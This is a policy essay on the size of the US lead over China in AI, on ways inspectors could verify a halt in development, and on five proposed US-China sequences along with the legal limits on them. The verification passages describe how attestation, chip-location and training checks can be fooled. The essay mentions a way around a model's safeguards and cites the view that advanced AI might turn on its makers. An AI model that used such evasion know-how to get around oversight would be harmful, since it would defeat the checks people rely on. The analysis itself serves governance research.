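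One common measure of a model is its *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If horizons double every *D* months, a lead of *L* months is a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*)

The commentator scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, uses a doubling time of about four months for the length of software engineering jobs that AI models can do. At that rate, a seven-month lead is a factor of about 3.4 (2^1.75), so when the leader's model can do a ten-hour job, the follower's can do a three-hour one. The doubling time is uncertain. METR, the research group that devised the measure, put it at 89 days since 2024 and about seven months since 2019 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, January 2026). METR also considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that level.

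| Lead | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 7 months | 5.0 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 9 months | 8.0 | 4.8 | 2.4 |

In CAISI's scores, a lead of this size means that if DeepSeek V4 Pro would complete a task half the time, GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, would complete it about 93 per cent of the time.

Neither figure makes an AI lead decisive in the way that having the only bomb was. A rival whose model does three-hour jobs can split many ten-hour jobs into smaller ones. The lead would matter much more if some important ability appeared only above a threshold. The Chrome test, where one side succeeded 20 times and the other not at all, shows what that might look like.

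A seven-month lead is much shorter than the atomic monopoly, so the closing-window argument is stronger here. But a follower that waits to match the leader's current capabilities will probably still be seven months behind when it does, because the leader will have advanced too. The lead starts to run out only if the leader stops advancing. Even then it might last longer than seven months, since a follower that has been learning from the leader's models would have nothing new to copy.

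The lag also limits what the leader can share. An offer to release models more than seven months old would give China very little that it didn't already have. There may still be a fair number of newer models to share. By scaling01's count, American companies released three leading models in the seven weeks before Kimi K3, and at that rate they would release about a dozen in seven months. The leader could therefore share its models in small steps, but it would have to share each one within months of its release, or China would gain little from it.

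### Whether the lead will shrink or grow

People who expect the lead to shrink point to imitation and open release. A follower can distil the leader's models, read its papers and avoid its dead ends. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so each Chinese company can build on the others' work. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports an October 2026 estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese models scored 3 per cent below their American rivals, down from 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. The estimate relied on one public leaderboard, where DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

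Imitation may also work less well for cyber attacks, where it matters most. The leading companies restrict what their public models will do in this area, so a rival has few good answers to copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation, or training on another model's answers, as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak results.

The case for a growing lead starts with compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, and that new capacity is doubling every nine months. China's chips are improving, but Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least a few more years.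 Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in late November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation might widen the gap to nine months.

AI could also widen the gap by speeding up AI research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, although its own models made the ratings. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Over half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security (September 2026).

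These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how fast the work goes. Chinese developers have also claimed that their own models speed up their research. If both countries follow the same accelerating path seven months apart, the lag in months stays the same but the gap in ability grows. A seven-month lead makes the leader's horizon 3.4 times as long as the follower's when horizons double every four months, and 11 times as long when they double every two.

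The evidence for sustained acceleration is weak so far. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen at a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Epoch also tested six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own work and concluded that they could not yet automate Epoch. The latest result, however, suggests that progress may be accelerating. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index, eight points above Fable 5.1, a gain that would take about seven months at the usual rate. One result does not establish a trend, but it would be unwise to assume that the rate will stay constant.

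### Checking that a leader has stopped

Inspectors would start with compute for the same reason that the consultants of 1946 started with uranium. Outsiders can already roughly estimate where the chips are, as Epoch's figures for each country show, but trade records will miss smuggled chips.

A chip could also help to prove its location. A trusted server sends it a question, and the chip signs the answer with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer arrives within a millisecond of the question being sent, the chip must be within 100 kilometres of the server. The host can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem nearer. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had built location software that customers could choose to install. The software may help owners find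 stolen chips, but a state hiding a data centre would not install it.

Inspectors could monitor large training runs by tracking power use and by asking the developer to save copies of the model at regular intervals. They would then pick some intervals at random, repeat the training and check whether they got the same result. If a developer had falsified a tenth of the intervals and inspectors repeated 20 of them, the inspectors would have about an 88 per cent chance of detecting the falsification. Researchers have tried versions of this on small models, but it is harder on large ones because chips don't always do their arithmetic in the same order, so an honest rerun can produce a slightly different result. The inspectors would also need the developer's data and code, which are among its most valuable secrets.

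A cap on training compute is simpler to define, but it doesn't freeze ability. Finke points out that models would keep improving because training data and methods would improve. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used less than a fifth of GPT-4's training compute for a model it released in September 2025, two and a half years after GPT-4. That model scored 19 points higher than GPT-4, and a cap at GPT-4's level would have allowed it. The cap would have to fall over time, and the signatories would have to agree on how fast.

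*Attestation* is a way to check what a machine is running. The hardware calculates a short fingerprint of the software and weights, signs it with a built-in key and sends it to the inspectors, who can compare it with an approved list without seeing the weights. Some chips on sale already have a form of attestation, but its designers mainly wanted to protect customers from snooping by cloud companies, whereas an inspector needs protection from the machine's owner. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. Using cheap equipment and physical access to a server, they extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD processors, and could then make unprotected work on Nvidia chips look protected. A state has physical access to every server on its territory, so inspectors could not yet rely on attestation if a state was determined to cheat.

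The most mature method is to test models directly, as CAISI and AISI do. But a test shows only what the tested model can do under those conditions. Rewording the instructions changed GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5 to 10 per cent, even though nobody was attempting deception. Testing also reveals nothing about a better model that the leader has kept to itself.

### What inspectors could not show

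None of these methods shows that every copy of the weights has been deleted. This completeness problem is worse than with plutonium because a file leaves no waste. A file is also much easier to keep than the toxin that a CIA official held back from Nixon. Even the leader may not know whether a copy survives. If a thousand people and machines had access to a model, and each had only a one in a thousand chance of keeping or leaking a copy, the chance that no stray copy exists would be 37 per cent.

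No one can show that researchers have forgotten how they built a model, so in practice, how much a leader has given up depends mostly on its compute. If it deletes its weights but leaves its chips idle in their data centres, it could restart in about the time it takes to find and load a saved copy. If it dismantles the data centres, it has to build new ones. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data centre allows twelve. Both times assume that the chips are available.

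If the follower needs seven months to match the leader's old models, a leader that can restart development in a week keeps nearly all of its head start. A leader that needs four months to restart has about three months left, and one that needs a year has lost its lead. Dismantling its chips is the most credible step a leader could take, because inspectors could watch. But the same chips run ordinary commercial services, so a leader that scrapped them would lose much of its capacity to run those services as well as its lead.

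Some researchers have proposed a reversible alternative, in which the signatories would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them could halt development by withholding its key. A leader could then give up control of its compute without destroying the chips, and the follower could respond if the leader stalled. Finke hopes somebody will build such a system, but he assumes in his analysis that the signatories don't have one.

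## 2024 to 2026: five sequences proposed for AI

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers, companies and commentators proposed plans for what the United States and China should do about the American lead in AI. Some want both countries to stop where they are. Others want the leader to help its rival catch up, trade a little of its technology for restraint, or pool its research with the rival's. Anthropic and others want the United States to protect its lead and negotiate later. Many of these writers worry less about the rival country than about *superintelligence*, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, which they fear nobody could control. Most write less about who goes first than the diplomats of 1946 did, so some of the breakdown positions below are inferred from what each side would hold.

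### Freeze first

In 2025 Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform, and require approval for runs above 10^22. The limit is deliberately low, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computation to train. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, would have to keep them at a monitored site. The treaty would also ban research on making general AI more capable, because better methods would let developers do more with the permitted computation. Companies could keep running their existing models.

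An appendix describes six stages:

1. The two governments issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and the like, and start tracking chips.
2. They exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems, including where their data centres are but not weights or algorithms. They also warn each other of large training runs.
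3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. The world works on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. Somebody builds it safely.

The paper presents this as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation, and sets no test for completing a stage. Neither country moves first. At the second stage, both give up the secrecy of their data centres, which is fairer than the uranium survey of 1946 because each side learns much the same about the other. The United States makes its real sacrifice at the fourth stage, when it stops training bigger models, so it would still have its whole lead if the talks collapsed in the third.

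### Whether a freeze fixes China in second place

Moscow complained in 1946 that the American plan would give one country a lasting advantage, and Beijing could say the same about a freeze. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan, but their text preserves much of it. The United States would stop adding to its lead but keep its best models, while China could not train models that large. Under Article XIII, no party gets access to another's models unless the owner agrees.

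The research ban matters as much here as the cap. The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, with a cap but no research ban, a Chinese developer could take a little over four years to match a model that had used 100 times the permitted compute. The ban is meant to stop developers from getting around the cap this way, for safety reasons unrelated to China. The United States also has about seven times as much AI compute as China, by Epoch AI's figures, so it could run many more copies of its better models.

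Still, China's second place in AI is a better position than the Soviet Union's in 1946, when the Soviets had no bomb. The draft also gives Beijing an equal say, which Washington never offered Moscow. The United States and China would be the initial members of an Executive Council that amends the treaty by consensus, and both would see everything the inspectors learned. Inspecting a suspected secret site would also require the council's consensus. As drafted, either government could apparently block an inspection of its own territory, which makes the treaty easier to sign but also much easier to cheat on.

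Whether China should accept a freeze that leaves it in second place depends on where it would otherwise end up. A freeze helps China if it expects to fall further behind, but hurts it if it expects to catch up. The reverse is true for the United States, which would gain from a freeze if it expected to lose its lead. Both governments could want one if each was pessimistic about its own prospects, or if they feared the technology more than each other. Scher and his colleagues are counting on fear of the technology, and argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade world leaders.

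Negotiators could also let China train models as capable as the best American ones before the cap applied to it. That would answer the complaint, but Washington would be agreeing to the parity that its export controls are supposed to delay.

Under the draft, a state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, before it goes, let inspectors remove or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the remaining parties may sabotage or bomb its data centres, and all parties agree in advance not to treat this as aggression. It is hard to imagine either superpower giving up its chips in order to leave, or bombing the other's data centres when both have nuclear weapons. The paper notes that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. More likely, both countries would go back to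 training on the chips they had kept, and the United States would start again from roughly its old lead. That prospect makes the risk of a breakdown easier for a leader to accept. A follower would have lost some time, but much less than the Soviet Union would have lost under a stalled Baruch Plan.

### When a freeze would end

A follower will accept second place more readily if it knows how long it has to stay there. Finke reviewed arms control and environmental treaties, from the Washington naval treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found that none specified the conditions under which it would end because it had achieved its purpose. Their terms for ending mostly cover what happens when a state wants to leave early.

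He recommends that a compute cap last five years. A new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, so that signatories could respond if an outsider began building a large data centre.

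The two freeze plans therefore have opposite defaults. The draft treaty has no end date, and its limits stay in force unless both superpowers agree to relax them, while Finke's limits lapse unless both agree to extend them. A follower that resents second place might prefer the fixed term, but the leader could also let the freeze lapse, and it would have more chips ready. Finke points out that developers who expect a fixed term to expire would spend the time preparing for the restart. The country able to prepare the most would gain the most.

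Conditions based on safety have a different weakness: people will try to manipulate them. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work towards meeting a condition whether or not AI has become safer. If the condition is an absence of AI accidents, somebody who wants the freeze to continue could cause one. If it depends on a particular state joining a global AI project, that state could prolong the freeze by staying out.

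### Catch-up first

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues would give China much more. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes their Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2040. They present it as a recommendation, not a forecast. Under the plan, AI developers publish their research, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier, and the two powers deliberately leave their data centres vulnerable to destruction.

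Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, has the two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then locate the existing chips and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side can audit. After that, they train more capable models under a shared ceiling, which both raise at the same rate. *Executive summary*, by hardlyworking1, adds a pause in all new training runs while the governments negotiate, before companies publish their algorithms and provide access to their models.

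Under Plan A, both sides give up the secrecy of their chips before the leader gives up the secrecy of its research. This is a controls-first order, but the controls apply to the leader and the follower at the same time, and what the leader hands over at the end is useful to the follower. Plan A goes further than the sharing pact that Stafford and Trager modelled, because the leader loses its lead instead of keeping it.

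The deal also has to achieve its purpose before a secret project could catch up. The plan is expected to find about 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and by its calculations a government using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to build an AI that gave it a decisive advantage.

In a podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Kokotajlo said that if the deal broke down after some years, the two countries would resume with ten or even a hundred times as much compute, so the race would go faster than if they had never stopped. If compute doubled every nine months, a tenfold increase would take about two and a half years and a hundredfold increase about five. He therefore wants the data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if it fails, so that things "return to the pre-deal status quo."

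If Plan A collapsed, the United States would have its old advantage in chips but none in know-how, because nobody can destroy published research and China would have everything the Americans had published. A late collapse would therefore leave the leader worse off, whereas under Baruch's plan an early collapse would have left the follower worse off.

According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, *AI 2040* itself estimates a roughly 48 per cent chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. He argues that the terms that would attract Beijing, namely access to algorithms and time for Chinese firms to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Better inspection can't settle this disagreement over terms, because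 it shows only whether each side is keeping its promises.

He also doubts that either government could carry out the plan. Private companies own the American data centres, Congress controls the money, and a treaty needs the Senate's approval. The Chinese government is good at directing companies but bad at admitting auditors, particularly near military work. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi collected common criticisms of the plan, including that America would never do it and that China would never do it.

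The plan's supporters argue, as Astral Codex Ten puts it, that an enforced tie would favour China because China is losing the race. But the same reason makes a tie unattractive to the United States, so the supporters concede half of Friedman's point.

In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo accepted that Plan A requires the United States, as the leading power, to restrain itself, but he said that AI is far more dangerous to its owner than nuclear weapons are. A country's bombs are very unlikely to go off by accident, and no president could use them to become a dictator at home. He thinks that under current conditions advanced AI would more likely than not turn on its makers, and that whoever controlled it could take over the country. On that view, the United States would be giving up a lead that it ought to be afraid to use. A president who believed this could rationally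 accept Plan A, but any other president would have little reason to. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of something like the plan happening at 5 to 20 per cent, which suggests they don't expect most presidents to believe it.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that he regretted writing a scenario in which almost nothing important happens until the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, because this may be easier and would make a deal more likely. The leader would then move first, much as Osgood recommended in 1962. Kokotajlo thinks the United States would lose little by this, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing one slows the other. That is probably true for a while, but a follower seven months behind can close much of the gap before it has nothing left to copy.

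Friedman worries that the threat to destroy data centres would tempt each side, in a crisis, to strike the other's before it lost its own. In his account, the plan puts Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the other power could easily reach them. Acheson feared in 1946 that a quarrel about something else might wreck the atomic agreement halfway through. Under Plan A, such a quarrel could also destroy a large part of both countries' economies.

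### Exchange

In a more modest approach, the leader shares some defensive or civilian AI in return for restraint it can check. *Before parity*, a spring 2026 article in China Books Review, proposes such a trade for Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that the company let only selected institutions use it. The United States would offer important Chinese firms on an agreed list tests of their own software with Mythos. Anthropic's engineers would run the tests, and the firms' use of the model would be capped.

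In return, China would show restraint. The article proposes that both governments refrain from attacking civilian infrastructure, and that deeper cooperation depend on measurable changes in Chinese behaviour in cyberspace. It also suggests that whenever a new model passes an agreed threshold, its developer should give others time to repair their defences. China would have to promise the same if it took the lead.

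The article doesn't settle whether access or restraint comes first, but the order matters less than usual because both sides can take small steps. Washington could admit one firm, wait three months and admit another. If the arrangement collapsed, the United States would still have the model and China would keep the repairs. The United States would mainly lose whatever flaws its own spies had been exploiting.

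The problem is on the Chinese side, because a firm that accepted the offer would be showing its code to American engineers who had the world's best tool for breaking into it. According to the article, the big Chinese platforms are unusually vulnerable because their designers allowed for government surveillance. This is the transparency-security trade-off again, and the follower must be transparent to receive the benefit as well as to prove its compliance. China could learn something about American intentions by starting with less sensitive software, although a patient intelligence agency would behave well during the trial. China will also get part of the benefit without accepting, as Western companies repair software that the whole world uses, and this makes the offer less valuable.

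Washington would also struggle to check the restraint. Governments deny their cyber operations, and a year with few detected attacks may mean that the hackers have stopped or that they have become harder to catch. A promise about declared data centres would be easier to check. Friedman favours limited steps of this kind, including inspections of declared civilian sites, advance notice of some activities and conditional relief from American export controls. Chips suit an exchange fairly well because the leader can release them in batches and stop, though it can't easily recall those it has delivered.

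Exchange is the easiest of the five sequences to begin, but it doesn't address the main problem, because both countries could keep such a bargain for years while racing to build superintelligence.

### Joint development

Goldstein and Salib (2025) note in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that a model costs nothing to copy, so the leader could close the gap at once by giving the follower its best one. They think disarmament is a poor example to follow because scrapping missiles frees money for something better, while giving up advanced AI also means giving up the medicines and inventions that would have come with it.

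Goldstein and Salib want the American and Chinese governments to set up a joint laboratory and keep it the best in the world. If the governments only promised to share their best models, either could develop a better one in secret and hand over something inferior. The laboratory would combine a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and receive both governments' AI investment. It would train one basic model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split the compute for running models about equally.

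Sharing compute equally would require the United States to give away much more than sharing a model, which can be copied for free. If the United States has 72 per cent of the world's AI compute and China has 10, an equal split between them means moving 31 percentage points to China, or over two fifths of what the United States has. Giving China new capacity instead would be easier for the United States. If world capacity doubled every nine months and China received everything the two countries would have added, it would catch up with the United States in about seven months.

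Both sides join at the same moment, so formally neither moves first. The leader still gives up more on the first day, when its researchers begin to explain what they know. China gives up its best independent laboratory, a serious loss for a government that values self-reliance. Goldstein and Salib don't discuss what happens if the joint laboratory breaks up. Each country would presumably leave with the latest model and its own researchers, who would have learned a great deal from the others. Each would also keep the compute on its territory, so the leader would be worse off if the breakup came after the compute was split.

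The obvious danger is still that a secret project could overtake the joint laboratory. Baruch's authority would have had the sole right to do research on atomic explosives, but this proposal lets other laboratories stay open. Goldstein and Salib rely on the joint laboratory having the best people and the most money. That should help, and a country would find it hard to hide the absence of its best researchers. But neither government could be sure that the joint laboratory was still ahead without knowing what was happening in the other's data centres, so the proposal would need much the same inspections as a freeze.

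They argue that a leader would agree to this because winning is dangerous. A country that sees itself falling hopelessly behind may attack while it still can. By cooperating, they say, the leader would only be "giving up a shot at ruling the world." This somewhat understates the sacrifice, because the United States would also give up a large commercial advantage, and the companies that have it would certainly object.

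### Lead first, negotiate later

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an early version of the opposite approach in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to secure a clear lead, keep advanced chips from its rivals, and offer the benefits of AI to countries that stopped competing with it. Scher and colleagues put the essay among plans to "race ahead while slowing opponents." In a later paper with two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and already have a substantial lead in compute. It said their main task was to avoid "squandering our advantage" by making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Anthropic sells AI models and would benefit from weaker Chinese competition, although that doesn't make the argument wrong.

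In this order the rivals are forced to move first. They lose access to chips, and the leader offers them something only after they accept its terms. The argument for this order is that a leader with a long lead has time to be careful, while one with a short lead can't slow down without losing it. But the AI Futures Project doubts that whoever wins the race will have much of a lead, or that the winner will slow down alone for the sake of safety.

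The commitment problem is also plainest in this order. A leader that has become dominant has little reason to share, and a follower that expects this has strong reason to resist beforehand. China Books Review warns that the further behind China thinks it is, the more sabotage will tempt it. If the strategy fails halfway, the United States is ahead but faces a rival with more reason to take risks.

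Kokotajlo told Lawfare that in the summer of 2026 about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition saying that the government should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this with other governments. By his account OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it, so Anthropic may be open to slowing down as well as to keeping a lead. If the US government slowed American companies before China had agreed to anything, they would use up some of the lead that Anthropic wanted to protect. That might be a good use of it, but any part of the seven months they used this way would not be available later.

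The same article in China Books Review makes a more basic objection to waiting. It argues from the history of nuclear weapons that credible talks on governance and control will be impossible until Beijing has comparable capabilities. If so, a leader that wants to negotiate from strength will have nobody to negotiate with. China has stayed about seven months behind on average, so the talks may never begin if it insists on strict parity.

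The arms control record supports a weaker version of this claim. The large matched nuclear cuts of 1987 and 1991 did come after parity. But the Soviet Union accepted much of the Western disarmament plan in May 1955, when the United States had more than ten times as many nuclear weapons, and Japan accepted a smaller navy in 1922. By 1955 the Soviet Union had its own bomb, which it had lacked in 1946. "Comparable" may therefore mean having the same kind of capability rather than an equal amount of it. China already has AI models that can do much of what American ones can, so by that standard it might be ready to negotiate now. If the standard is equal capability, China would become ready just as the leader no longer had a lead to offer.

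### The five orders side by side

The table assumes that each arrangement collapses partway through, after both sides have kept their promises up to that point.

| Order | Who moves first | What the leader gives, and when | What rivals forgo first | Breakdown position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze first | Both together | Further progress, once the treaty takes effect | The secrecy of their data centres, then the chance to match existing American models | In practice, close to where both started. Each knows more about the other's data centres. |
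| Catch-up first | Both together, or the leader if it regulates at home first | Its research, after both sides have put their chips under audit | The secrecy of their chips, and training outside audited sites | Both return to their old compute if the new data centres are destroyed. The follower keeps the research. |
| Exchange | Either, in small steps | Limited access to defensive or civilian AI, for as long as the restraint lasts | Some cyber operations, and the privacy of any code they submit for testing | The leader keeps its model. The follower keeps the repairs. |
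| Joint development | Both together | Its best models and know-how at the merger, and an equal share of compute | Their best independent laboratory | Both have the latest joint model. Each keeps the compute on its own territory. |
| Lead first | The rivals, under pressure | A share of the benefits, after rivals accept its terms | Advanced chips | The leader is ahead. The follower is behind and has more reason to take risks. |

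## 2025 to 2026: law, companies and the two governments' positions

All five sequences eventually require an American president to give China something or to restrain American companies. In 2026 he could do some of this by letter but needed Congress for much of the rest, and private companies owned the most valuable things he might offer.

### Chips, weights and foreign employees

Export control is the US government's main legal tool for protecting the American lead. The Commerce Department decides which goods, software and technology a company needs a licence to send abroad. The law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a *deemed export*, so a laboratory may need a licence before some of its own staff can see its work.

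The rules are clearest for chips. On 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the best one China could buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said Chinese firms had ordered few H200s as they tried to develop their own chips. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions, including on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The department can loosen its rules, so a president could offer China better chips largely on his own authority, unless Congress passed a law to stop him.

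The rules for models are less settled. The government extended export controls to model weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration declined to enforce that rule, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. Using a model over the internet was a separate matter. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department held that remote use of software on a server is not an export if the user receives neither the source code nor the technology behind it. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

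### The order against Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to two models it had launched that week, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had extra safeguards to make it suitable for the public.

The order covered foreigners in the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It objected that the method revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*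 (Gold, 2026) identifies Amazon as the company that reported the problem to the government.

Lutnick relied on two powers. One lets the department place interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other is meant to keep exports away from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The Mayer Brown lawyers accepted that worries about foreign spies had some factual basis, but they said that using these grounds against every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. The department had also never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, and it contradicted its own published opinions by counting remote access as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

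On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos and let Anthropic's foreign employees use it again. On 30 June it withdrew the controls altogether. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. OpenAI had meanwhile limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

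A president's practical power over these companies may therefore be greater than his legal power. But the episode should worry a follower considering trading restraint for access. The United States cut off British and Canadian users along with Chinese ones and restored access 18 days later, both without a vote. China would hold any access it bargained for on similar terms. The order also took no capability away from the United States, since Anthropic kept both models.

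### Models with shareholders

In 1946 the American government owned the bombs and the plants, but the Atomic Energy Act restricted what Truman could share. A president in 2026 has more freedom to permit sharing, but the government doesn't own the technology he would be sharing. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* reported in June that Anthropic had recently been valued at $965 billion and was preparing to list its shares. Much of that value presumably depends on models and methods that competitors lack. The company's directors could hardly give them to a Chinese competitor just because the President had promised them, and shareholders would probably sue if they did.

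Export law doesn't solve this problem, because a licence permits a company to share its technology but doesn't oblige it to.

A company may also refuse its own government. News Ghana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* (2026) describes a dispute in which Anthropic would not let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a label it usually reserves for contractors tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. An appeals court refused to suspend the designation, but another judge blocked a wider ban on government use of the company's models. A company willing to fight the Pentagon in court over terms of use would very likely fight an order to give its weights to China.

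### What Congress would have to approve

There is no obvious way under existing law to force such a transfer. In 1952 the Supreme Court held that Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for private property it takes, and in 1984 the Court held that trade secrets can count as property. A president would therefore probably need a new statute and, at Anthropic's valuation, possibly hundreds of billions of dollars for compensation.

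The American government can more easily make a company disclose information to it. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, which also dates from the Korean War, requiring developers to report large training runs and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such reports would help the United States declare its AI activities to inspectors, but the power to collect a company's secrets does not include the power to share them with a rival state.

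| Possible offer to China | Can the President make it alone? | What else he would need |
|---|---|---|
| Compare testing methods and warn of incidents | Yes | Nothing, unless the information belongs to a company |
| Allow sales of better chips | Largely | Companies willing to sell |
| Give Chinese firms access to a restricted model | He can permit it | The developer's consent |
| Hand over weights or unpublished research | No | The developer's consent, or a new law and compensation |
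| Cap training by American companies | Doubtful | A new law, or companies that comply voluntarily |
| Bind later presidents | No | A treaty or an agreement that Congress approves |

If all 100 senators vote, 34 can defeat a treaty. Congress can instead approve an agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did with the SALT I limits on missile launchers in 1972. A 1961 law requires the President to have either a treaty or legislation before committing the country to militarily significant limits on its armaments. Whether a commercial AI model is an armament is debatable. A president who argued that it wasn't could sign an agreement without Congress, but a successor could abandon it the same way. A treaty capping training runs would probably also need a separate statute to bind American companies, which both houses would have to pass.

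Some members of Congress would go further than the administration. In late November VOA reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. There is little sign that a majority agrees with her.

### Washington's position

In January 2025 Trump signed an order making it American policy to maintain and increase the country's global dominance in AI. That September his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of the technology.

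The administration has since agreed to talk to China, but it presents the talks as a benefit of the United States' lead in AI. In May 2026 Bessent said he did not think there would be discussions on AI if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In September he said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. On 14 September Trump called efforts to slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

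Bessent set out the policy more fully in New York on 10 November. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he says he expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue he described included no commitment to slow development.

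After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and he later announced some "joint guardrails". But he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI is short for "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI), and Bessent said, "We must stay ahead" (both remarks are in Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*). VOA also quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

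These statements are compatible if Trump means a few rules that the two governments agree between themselves and nobody else enforces. They are hard to reconcile with any of the plans that need international inspectors. If Bessent is right that China negotiates only because the United States is ahead, Washington also has no reason to accept a later stage in which it loses that lead.

### Beijing's position

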